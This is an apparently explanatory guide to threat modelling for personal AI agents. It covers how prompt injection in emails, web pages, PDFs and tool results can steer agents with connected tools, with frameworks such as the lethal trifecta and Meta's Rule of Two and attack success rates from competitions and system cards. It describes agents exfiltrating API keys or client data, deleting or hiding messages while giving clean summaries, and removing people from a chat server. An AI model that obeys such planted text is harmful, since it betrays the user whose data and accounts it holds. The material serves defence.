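# Threat modelling for personal AI agents: what a prompt injection could do with the tools you connect

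## How text written by a stranger can steer a connected agent

An AI agent is a language model that can act over several steps on a user's behalf and call tools, which are functions such as reading a file, sending an email or opening a web page. Users typically give an agent tools by adding connectors, which are links to their accounts and apps. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one agent work with tools from many makers.

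Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the spread of such agents beyond specialists to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary people began letting products such as Codex, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code manage their calendars, read and write their files and control their browsers. The reporter, who was wary at first, now has agents triage email, fill out expense reports and make hair appointments.

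Connected agents have a security problem that older chatbots, which had no tools and read no outside content, hardly had. Prompt injection is text that a third party places in content the agent reads and that makes the agent do something the user did not ask for. The agent comes across the text during ordinary work and acts on it using access the user has already granted, so the attacker does not have to break into anything.

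### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a mailbox and types "summarise my unread email". The agent works from a context window, a single stream of text that holds everything the model can take into account. One run of the agent with one context window is a session. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, set out the general workflow of an agent, and the request passes through it like this:

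1. Before the user types anything, the context window already holds text from the agent's developer: guidelines for the agent's behaviour and descriptions of the available tools. For a mailbox these might cover searching, opening, sending and deleting messages.
2. The agent adds the user's request to that text.
3. The agent passes the whole text to the model, which returns a decision. The decision is either a tool call or a final answer. In this case it is a call that fetches the unread messages.
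4. The agent makes the call. The mail service returns the messages, and the agent adds them to the same stream of text.
5. The agent passes the text, now longer, back to the model, which chooses the next call. It might open an attachment, fetch more messages or write the summary.
6. The cycle of decision, call and result repeats until the model treats the task as complete, and the user sees the answer.

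A stranger's instruction enters at step 4 and takes effect at step 5. Before then, it can sit in the inbox for weeks without doing anything. At step 5, the model chooses its next action based on text that the stranger partly wrote. If the model treats a sentence in one of the messages as part of its task, it may make a call the user never wanted, and the user may still receive a good summary at the end. Choi and colleagues give the example of an email that leads the agent to drop the user's request and forward confidential messages to the attacker.

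Although the request in this example asked only for reading, the agent can still use any tool the connector allows, because the tool descriptions entered the context window at step 1. If the connector can send mail, the agent can send mail during a summarising task. The wording of the request still matters somewhat. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that a very broad instruction, such as asking an agent to review all email and take whatever action it thinks necessary, makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. A specific request makes it harder for a planted instruction to pass as part of the task, but it doesn't remove the agent's access to the tools.

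Because the agent calls tools in a loop, a planted text can influence several calls in a row, such as a search through old mail followed by an outgoing message. The text also generally stays in the context window for the rest of the session, so a user who moves straight on to another task may carry the stranger's text into it.

### Why the model has no reliable marker of who wrote what

Conventional software keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. A mail program, for example, displays a message but has no mechanism for carrying out instructions written in it. According to Choi and colleagues, the root cause of prompt injection is that an agent's context combines instructions and retrieved data without an enforced boundary between them.

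The context window does contain labels. When a mail tool returns a message, the sender's address and the message's identifier normally come from the mail service's own records, while the sender can write anything in the subject and body. Punctuation and field names mark where each part starts and ends. A conventional program follows these markings strictly, but a language model interprets them probabilistically, along with the rest of the text, so it can misjudge who wrote what.

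Developers can train models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions and to ignore injected ones. OpenAI does this and adds monitoring and other protections. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison argues against relying on such defences. Models do not behave identically on every run, and an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in an unlimited number of ways, so success in testing does not guarantee that a defence will work every time. Models have changed since he wrote that in June 2025, and how often an attack succeeds now depends heavily on the model and the defences around it. The underlying structure has changed less, and Choi and colleagues, writing a year later, still conclude that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data.

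Their work also shows that a model can go wrong without obeying anybody's instruction, by taking planted text for a trusted fact. In one demonstration, a coding agent mistook a stranger's comment on a software project for one by the project's maintainer, and ran harmful commands as a result. The agent was still doing the job its user had set, but with false information, so a user watching the screen can't assume that an agent is safe because it appears to be sticking to its task. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the problems that the researchers reported to them.

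### What the term covers

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a long-standing attack on websites. A site pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input as though the site's programmer had written it. Both attacks are possible because the system mixes trusted and untrusted text.

OpenAI defines prompt injection much as Willison does, as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. But OpenAI classes it as social engineering and compares it to phishing, where a fraudulent message tricks a person into giving something away. The comparison shows how little the attacker needs. It may also suggest that the problem is just a weakness in the model that better training will fix. On Willison's account, training only makes the error rarer, because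 trusted and untrusted text still arrive together. For someone deciding what to connect, Willison's reading is more prudent because it does not depend on future improvements.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and an ordinary request from them can set off the attack. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules, for instance by producing dangerous instructions it would normally refuse to give. Willison describes the usual damage from a jailbreak as embarrassment for the vendor, and he observes that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

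An agent can also cause harm through its own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder or sending a draft too early because it misunderstood a request. The results can look the same as those of a prompt injection, and limiting what the agent can do reduces both risks. But mistakes are more or less random and many do little damage, while an attacker picks the outcome, aims at whatever is most valuable, and can try again with different wording.

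### Where strangers can write

Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that could have come from someone the user doesn't trust. Choi and colleagues list emails, web pages, shared documents, product reviews and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Willison notes that images can carry instructions too. The table lists the common entry points and, for each, the kind of everyday request that leads an agent to read it.

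| Entry point | Who can write there | A request that brings it in |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | "Summarise my unread email" |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send the user an invitation | "What do I have on this week?" |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post on the site | "Compare these three hotels" |
| Reviews and comments | Customers and other account holders | "Is this vacuum cleaner any good?" |
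| Shared documents | Everyone with editing or commenting rights | "List the action points in this file" |
| Code repositories | On a public project, often anyone with an account | "Look through the open issues" |
| Other tool results | Whoever wrote the material that the tool fetched | Any request that uses the tool |

The last row is in a sense the general case, because every other item in the table also reaches the model as the result of a tool call. The origin of the text matters more here than who delivered it. A search tool may work as intended and still return a paragraph written by an attacker. Similarly, a colleague the user trusts may forward a newsletter or paste in text from a website, and the agent will read the stranger's words inside the colleague's message.

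An attacker can use any of these entry points without knowing a password or having access to the user's device. The agent is already signed in, so the attacker only needs to influence what it does next. In Willison's example, anyone who can email the user can, in effect, write to the user's agent.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on a wide range of products. Willison's essay lists seventeen, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including assistants from Google, Microsoft, Slack and Anthropic. In *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that researchers had found a way around the guardrails of the agent Manus. These cases show that the attack works on finished commercial products, but they are much weaker evidence of how often criminals use it, since most of Willison's examples came from researchers and the vendors fixed almost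 all of them promptly. Willison adds that vendors can fix their own products but not a combination of tools that a user has put together from several sources.

### How many people have connected their accounts

The most specific figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Its 2026 consumer survey gives 36% for email, 33% for browsers, 27% for calendars and 20% for financial accounts. As an investor, the firm has an interest in the success of agents. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) opens with a message congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing, from "your partners at Menlo Ventures".

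There appears to be no independent count to check them against. More neutral polls track how often people use AI, which is a looser measure because someone who asks a chatbot questions every day may never have connected an account to it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about a quarter use chatbots daily. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that, in polling by the research institute Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. According to Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026), the vast majority of people use free chatbots to search the web and do not run agents to manage their lives.

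Surveys of willingness are somewhat more relevant. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports on an October 2026 poll of 2,026 US adults, in which 34% would give an agent access to their calendar, 15% would share financial information and 32% would share nothing. SEON sells fraud prevention, so its commercial interest is opposite to Menlo's. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, because people who have connected a financial account should be a subset of those willing to share financial information, yet Menlo's 20% is larger than SEON's 15%. Menlo may have surveyed more enthusiastic people, or respondents may have understood the two questions differently. SEON also found that 68% use an AI agent every week for a personal task, which suggests that many people call an ordinary chatbot an "agent".

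PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* reports that consumers are increasingly connecting assistants to bank and card accounts. But only 16% of respondents between July and September 2026 were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in the autumn of 2025.

Probably only a minority of people have connected sensitive accounts, and Menlo's percentages are better treated as a high estimate. Even a small minority may make the attack worthwhile, because email costs almost nothing to send in bulk and a sender can plant an instruction in a million messages without knowing which recipients have an agent reading their mail.

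### Four questions and one assumed attacker

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system and what harm would follow. Security engineers use elaborate methods for large systems, but a person with a few connectors can do most of this work by asking what is worth protecting, who could attack, how they would get in, and what they could then do.

A mailbox contains more to protect than old correspondence. It usually receives password-reset messages for its owner's other accounts, and it holds other people's confidences. Attackers could range from a fraudster writing to everyone on a stolen list to a former partner or business rival with one target in mind. They would get in by sending a message, and what they could do after that depends on the agent's tools. The user has the most control over this last part, because they can't stop strangers from sending email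 but can decide whether the agent that reads it can also send, delete or browse.

The answers depend on how powerful the attacker is. Choi and colleagues use an assumption that is standard in research on prompt injection and also suits individual users. They assume that the agent, its tools and the connected services are honest and work as designed. The attacker can only write content that the agent will later retrieve, and cannot alter the agent, the developer's guidelines or the user's request. For their own planning, users need only assume that the attacker can write to a single source, such as the inbox or one web page.

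This leaves out some real dangers, including stolen passwords, dishonest companies and connectors built to steal. Those call for other precautions, mainly care about what to install and whom to trust. Assuming such a weak attacker is useful because almost anyone could be one. If a set of tools would let this person do serious damage, it is unsafe even if the companies behind it are reputable.

The possible damage varies greatly with the tools connected. An agent that can only read a mailbox and summarise it for its owner might be tricked into giving a false summary, which is harmful if the owner acts on it. According to Willison, theft becomes possible when the same agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally.

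## Why private data plus an outbound channel is high risk

Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Private data means information or credentials whose disclosure would harm the user or someone else. An outbound channel is any action that can pass information to someone outside, such as sending an email or loading a web address. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for the transfer of private data to an attacker through such a channel.

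### How the conditions form a chain

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, illustrate the theft with a user who has connected tools for searching a social network, reading files on their computer and sending email. It happens in three steps:

1. The user asks for the latest posts about an academic conference. The agent fetches them, including one that an attacker wrote to match the search.
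2. The attacker's text leads the agent to open a settings file on the user's computer. The file contains API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach online services.
3. The agent emails the contents of the file to the attacker.

If the agent runs without asking for confirmation, the user may not notice anything unusual. The attacker needed a place to post and an address to receive the keys, but did not need to know what was on the computer.

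Each step depends on a different property of the setup, so removing any one property stops the theft. The attacker's text doesn't reach the model without the social network tool, and the agent has no keys to send if it can't access files. If the agent can read the keys but can't send anything out, the keys stay in the context window.

Removing a property is more dependable than detecting attacks, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, however persuasive the planted text is. Filter vendors often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

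In principle, a user could remove any of the three. Willison considers the outbound channel generally the easiest to give up, and an agent that can't read private data or outside content is much less useful to most people. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering on personal accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting the network requests that could carry data away. Planted text can still enter the conversation and distort the answer, though.

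### Why two of the conditions already justify a high rating

Before connecting a tool, a user can usually find out what private data it can access and whether it can send anything. It is much harder to be sure that no stranger's text will ever reach the agent.

Strangers can add content to many private sources, such as inboxes and calendars, so connecting one gives the agent untrusted content along with the private data.

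Some outbound channels also let in untrusted content, and web access is one of them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests, and that sites commonly log these addresses. An agent that loads web pages can therefore send information to a site in the address and receive the site owner's text in return.

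A source can also change after the user has connected it. A collection of notes that held only the user's own writing in January may include a downloaded report by March. Willison describes an attack of this kind, which the researcher Abi Raghuram demonstrated in September 2025 on the agent in Notion, an app for notes and documents. The user only had to ask for a summary of a PDF. Planted text in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, then led the agent to read a list of clients and send their details out through its web search tool.

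For these reasons, it makes sense to assume that any agent with private data and an outbound channel also reads untrusted content, and to rate that combination as high risk from the start. This assumption will sometimes be wrong. For example, an agent that reads one folder of the user's own documents and can email only the user gives a stranger no obvious way in. But to justify a lower rating, the user would have to know who can write to everything the agent reads, and that knowledge would have to stay accurate for as long as the connection lasts.

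A high rating reflects what an attacker could take more than how often anyone tries. The best-known attacks are still research demonstrations, but *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, cites an April 2026 study in which Google found prompt injections on public web pages, including some that tried to exfiltrate data. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

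### Three versions of the rule

Willison's trifecta is about data theft, but an attacker can also do damage without stealing anything, for example by making an agent delete a year of appointments. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of security mistakes in MCP tools, separates these two kinds of harm. In a breach of confidentiality, sensitive content reaches somewhere an attacker controls. In a breach of integrity, the agent takes a high-impact action without authorisation, such as sending a message, altering a file or transferring money.

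Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers both kinds. It builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

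An agent changes state when it, for example, deletes a file, moves a meeting or makes a payment. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta says the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) uses source and sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Examples of sinks are sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. Private data is not a separate condition, but it makes a sink more dangerous, since sending out a password does far more harm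 than sending out a weather forecast.

OpenAI explains the approach by comparing an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it sets a limit on refunds that applies even when a lie succeeds. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard. When the system detects that the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

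| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Source and sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| What an attack needs | Private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel | Untrusted input, sensitive access, and the power to change things or communicate | A way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous |
| Harm covered | Theft of data | Theft and unauthorised actions | Theft and unauthorised actions |
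| Remedy | Avoid the combination | Allow two at most, or supervise | Limit the damage that a successful manipulation can do |
| Main audience | Users who combine tools, and developers | Developers | Developers |

All three versions are based on the premise that some planted text will get past the model's defences, and that the setup has to limit what happens next. They differ in how much a user needs to know. Source and sink analysis is the most flexible, because an agent can keep a dangerous capability with a suitable limit on it. But the user has to trust that the limit works, and usually can't inspect it. The trifecta consists of three yes-or-no questions that a user can mostly answer alone. The most practical approach for an individual is probably to use the trifecta to check for the risk of theft, and then ask separately what the agent could change, a question Meta's rule adds.

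### Meta's Email-Bot in three configurations

Meta explains its rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new messages, looks through old ones for context and sends replies. An attacker sends the user a spam email containing text that tells Email-Bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them in a new message. The attack works because Email-Bot reads mail from strangers, can see the whole inbox and can write to anyone. Meta describes three ways to prevent it, each of which removes one of these abilities.

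One way to reduce the risk is to let Email-Bot process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The spam message then never enters the context window, and the bot can still access the inbox and send freely. This works only if the filter runs before the model sees any mail. It can still fail if a friend forwards a stranger's text or loses control of their account.

Another option is to keep the bot away from sensitive data and systems. Meta's example is a test environment, where an attacker could take over the bot without meaningful effect. This restriction would defeat the purpose of an assistant for someone's main mailbox, but a user could approximate it by giving the agent a separate address that receives newsletters but nothing confidential.

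The remaining configuration lets Email-Bot read everything, including spam, but send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. This is likely to suit most individual users, since Email-Bot can still summarise mail and search old messages. The mail tool or the agent's software has to enforce the restriction, because planted text may override a list of trusted recipients that exists only as an instruction to the model. Checking drafts can also fail because, as Meta acknowledges, people sometimes approve a warning without reading it.

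Meta applies the rule to three other imaginary agents. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's personal details, so it must ask before it books or pays for anything, and it may not visit web addresses that it has composed itself. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it runs in a sandbox that limits what it can reach, and its browser isn't signed in to anything. A coding agent inside a company can access and change important systems, so the company filters what the agent reads by author.

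Of these, the research assistant is the easiest for an individual to copy. Someone who wants an agent to compare insurance policies can let it browse in a signed-out window and leave their email disconnected. Anything they type in the request is still exposed, and Meta recommends telling the user how the agent might share their data.

### Changing the configuration during a session

The rule applies to a session, and an agent may move from one permitted configuration to another during it. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet but not to private systems. When it needs the private systems, it loses the ability to communicate. It might research hotels online, then go offline and compare the results with the dates in the user's diary.

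The order matters because a planted instruction from one of the hotel pages may still be in the context window after the change. The agent can then read the diary but can't send its contents anywhere. If it went back online, the session could contain the planted text, the diary and an outbound channel, so the agent has to stay offline for the rest of the session.

If an agent has no such switch, the user can run two sessions instead. The first does the research, and the second starts with a fresh context window and can access the diary but not the web. If the user pastes the first session's whole output into the second, any planted text may go with it. Copying only the facts needed, such as the hotels' names and prices, reduces this risk.

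Some agents also have a memory that carries information from one session to the next. McKerchar distinguishes planted text that disappears when a session ends from planted text saved to memory, which can influence every later session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) leaves unclear whether changing state includes the agent's own internal state, a question raised in an annotated copy on a security researcher's website. It is safer for users to assume that it does, and to turn memory off for sessions that read a lot of outside content.

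### The dispute over the word "safe"

Meta illustrated its rule with a diagram of three overlapping circles. In the original version, Meta labelled the area where all three meet "Danger" and the areas where only two meet "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a summary from the week of publication.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covered harms that his trifecta had left out. But he objected to the diagram because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may cause harm even without access to private data. He also noted that making an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple.

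Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on the forum Hacker News that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without such access can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security. Meta's team accepted the criticism of the label and changed "Safe" to "Lower risk". They described the rule as a minimum needed to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and did not claim that it was sufficient.

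Ayzenberg's explanation makes the rule consistent, but applying it then depends heavily on what the user counts as sensitive. Few people would call a family calendar or a club's group chat a sensitive system, but each must count as one under the rule if a stranger could delete the calendar or expel people from the chat.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) demonstrates such damage. The researchers tested whether someone other than an agent's owner could keep control of it through an external document that person could edit. The agent followed the planted instructions. It tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a Discord chat server, sent unauthorised emails and shared the altered document with other agents. None of these actions required sending out private data. On Ayzenberg's reading, the agent had all three properties because the chat server and email account were sensitive systems.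 Someone checking only for private data could easily have missed the danger. This single staged case shows that such damage is possible, but not how common it is.

The other pairs carry risks as well. An agent that can't send or change anything can still misinform its user. Meta lists this among the less serious outcomes that its rule doesn't prevent, but it may not be minor for the person affected. For example, a planted instruction could change the account number in the agent's summary of an invoice. If the user then pays that account, the attack succeeds even though the agent has no outbound channel. Meta's rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes.

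### Rating common tools

The table applies the three properties to common tools. Web fetch means loading public pages without signing in, and a shell runs commands on a computer. The ratings assume typical permissions, and a particular connector may allow more or less.

| Tool | Brings in untrusted content | Reaches private data or a sensitive system | Sends information out or changes things |
|---|---|---|---|
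| Reading email | Yes, from anyone who has the address | Yes, including password resets | No, if it can only read |
| Sending email | No | Partly, because it acts in the user's name | Yes |
| Calendar, with editing | Yes, through invitations | Yes, including plans and contacts | Yes, through invitations, changes and deletions |
| Web fetch | Yes, from any page it loads | No | Yes, because an address can carry data |
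| Notes, read only | No, as long as the user wrote them all | Yes | No |
| Shell | Yes, if it can download | Yes, including files the user can open | Yes |
| Payments | Sometimes, in descriptions and references | Yes, including balances and past payments | Yes, by moving money |

A calendar with editing rights has all three properties, although many people would consider it less sensitive than email. A shell is the most powerful tool in the table because it can perform every step of an attack by itself. Connectors that bundle several functions can do the same. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP connector, which could read public comments from strangers, open the user's private projects and publish changes that exposed the projects' contents.

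An agent that can read email already has two of the properties, even if it can't send anything. Meta's rule permits this. But unless somebody supervises the agent, the rule doesn't permit any other tool in the same session that can send information out.

### How properties add up across tools

An agent combines the properties of all its tools. Notes that only the user has written contain private data, but they don't bring in untrusted content or send information out. Web fetch can do both, but it doesn't reach anything private. An agent connected to the notes and web fetch has all three properties.

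Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether a restaurant in their travel notes is still open. The agent looks up the name in the notes and loads the restaurant's website, where somebody has planted an instruction. The agent follows the instruction, opens a different note, and requests a web address that contains part of that note's text. The owner of the address can read the text in the site's log. The notes tool and the web tool both worked normally, and someone who reviewed them separately might reasonably have approved each one.

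A similar real-world case came to light in July 2026. The ordinary Claude chatbot could remember details from past conversations and load web pages. To prevent this kind of data theft, Anthropic had restricted which addresses it could load. According to Willison, the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the restriction and built a website that led Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. The private data came from the chatbot's memory, so a user who considered only their connected accounts when assessing the risk would have missed it.

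*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the general pattern as an attack across three systems. The agent reads the attacker's instructions in one, takes data from another and sends it out through a third. It connects systems that the attacker can't reach directly. For example, a company database may have no internet connection, but an agent that can query it and send email provides one.

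Zhao and colleagues measured how common the three properties are among publicly available MCP tools. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents. A language model classified the tools from their descriptions, and human reviewers checked the results. The researchers then ran the tools in a real application to check which could do what their descriptions suggested. They confirmed at least one of the three properties in 1,062 tools. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send information out.

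Only two tools had all three properties, and one of them was a tool for running commands. Another 17 had two properties, and 1,043 had just one. Reviewing the tools individually would therefore find very few that could carry out a theft alone. But the single-property tools can form more than 33 million sets of three that together cover all the properties. People don't connect tools at random, so that number doesn't measure anyone's actual risk, but it shows why a list of approved tools is a poor substitute for checking the combination. The census covered only servers that were easy to install automatically, and connectors built into commercial assistants may have a different mix of properties.

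Removing one tool may not remove the property it provided, because another connected tool may provide it too. A user who worries about data theft might disable email sending but leave web fetch connected, and the agent would still have an outbound channel. To remove the property, the user has to disconnect or restrict every tool that provides it. It also helps to review a previously acceptable setup whenever the user adds a tool. An agent that only reads email and a calendar has no outbound channel, but it gains one as soon as the user adds web fetch to look up train times.

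However, people want agents that do all of these things. McKerchar calls the dangerous combination "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be effective. Meta also expects that some popular uses will not fit its rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

Anthropic has suggested that the combination may no longer be so dangerous in its own coding agent. In August 2026 it published an outside evaluation it had commissioned, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. This mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automated check. Willison said he would love to believe it, but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of the check could stop one type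 of attack, which uses a malicious software package. The evaluation concerned coding agents, so it is weak evidence about the safety of an assistant assembled from a mailbox, a notes app and a web tool.

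## How often planted instructions work, and why to plan for success

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts that make the agent carry out the attacker's action. Published rates range from zero, as in Anthropic's zero in 720, to more than three in four, depending on the model, the kind of tool and how many tries the attacker gets.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

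Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios. In each, an agent was doing a harmless task for a user, and the participant could plant text in one place, such as an email, a file or a web page. Eighteen scenarios gave the agent tools for things like shopping, health care, finance and home automation. Fifteen involved code, and in eight the agent used a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. The participant's goal was always related to the user's task, so that the harmful action would not look out of place.

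In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a fake marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

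Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The rates for two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Across all models, attacks worked more often in the scenarios with everyday tools (4.8%) than in those with screens (3.1%) or code (2.5%). The everyday-tool scenarios are the closest match to an agent connected to a mailbox and a calendar.

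These rates are lower than the rate of harm because they count only attacks that also stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the conditions for staying hidden in only about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share was 24%. An attack that the user notices afterwards may still have sent the email or deleted the file.

Other features of the competition also raised the success rates. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger sending spam knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, and warn against using them to measure security in real deployments. The bound is less reassuring when the attacker knows the victim, as a former partner may know which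 assistant the victim has and what they ask it every morning.

The models also date from 2025, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Some of the paper's co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest. But participants saw only randomised names for the models, so they could not easily attack one company's models harder than another's.

### What the newest system cards measured

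A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. The cards for the current models report much lower success rates than the competition did for most of the 2025 models, but they use several different tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test in which an automated attacker put malicious instructions in outside content. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for earlier technology. OpenAI also trains its models against the same family of automated attackers, which may explain part of the improvement. The card also reports a test in which Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, with Astra's safeguards on. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

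OpenAI also built a simulated message board filled with instructions to do things such as disclose private information, and let each model come across it during a browsing task. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary browsing.

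Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported prompt injection test. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is weaker than earlier models in one respect, so it is safer to assume that it is about as resistant as Opus 5 than that it is better in every way.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on attacks from Gray Swan's early 2026 competition and in three settings where the attacks came from an automated attacker or professional testers. The Opus 5 results below come from its card and are for the model with reasoning on and without extra safeguards.

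| Model | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected Gray Swan attacks from early 2026 to April | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Selected Gray Swan attacks from early 2026 | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Operating a screen, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 of 14 scenarios |
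| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, with 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 of 129 scenarios |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly because the two companies used different sets of attacks. However, both cards include GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's card, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better, although each company was reporting on its own product.

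With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, the number of successful browsing attacks fell to zero across 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, but a limited number of trials can't establish that the true rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of similar scenarios, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no successes in 129. For the 720 attempts in Claude Code, the corresponding rate is about 0.4%, provided the attempts were independent.

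A good result for one product may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Extended reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, it more than halved the attack success rate in coding but raised the rate in browsing from 17.8% to 31.5%.

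Cheaper models can also be less resistant to prompt injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test. Developers can use Haiku 5.5 as a helper that takes on coding work for those larger models, so even if a user picks a product for its most resistant model, a less resistant one may read some of the content.

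### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.5%, the rate at which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the competition, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts, passes 50% at the 139th, and reaches 92% after 500. Only attacks count as attempts, so 500 ordinary newsletters in a mailbox add none.

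Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is inaccurate, and figures published by several developers show the size of its error. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts in a Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, over nine times the competition rate for the same model. The table compares that result and Anthropic's later ones with the formula's predictions.

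| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

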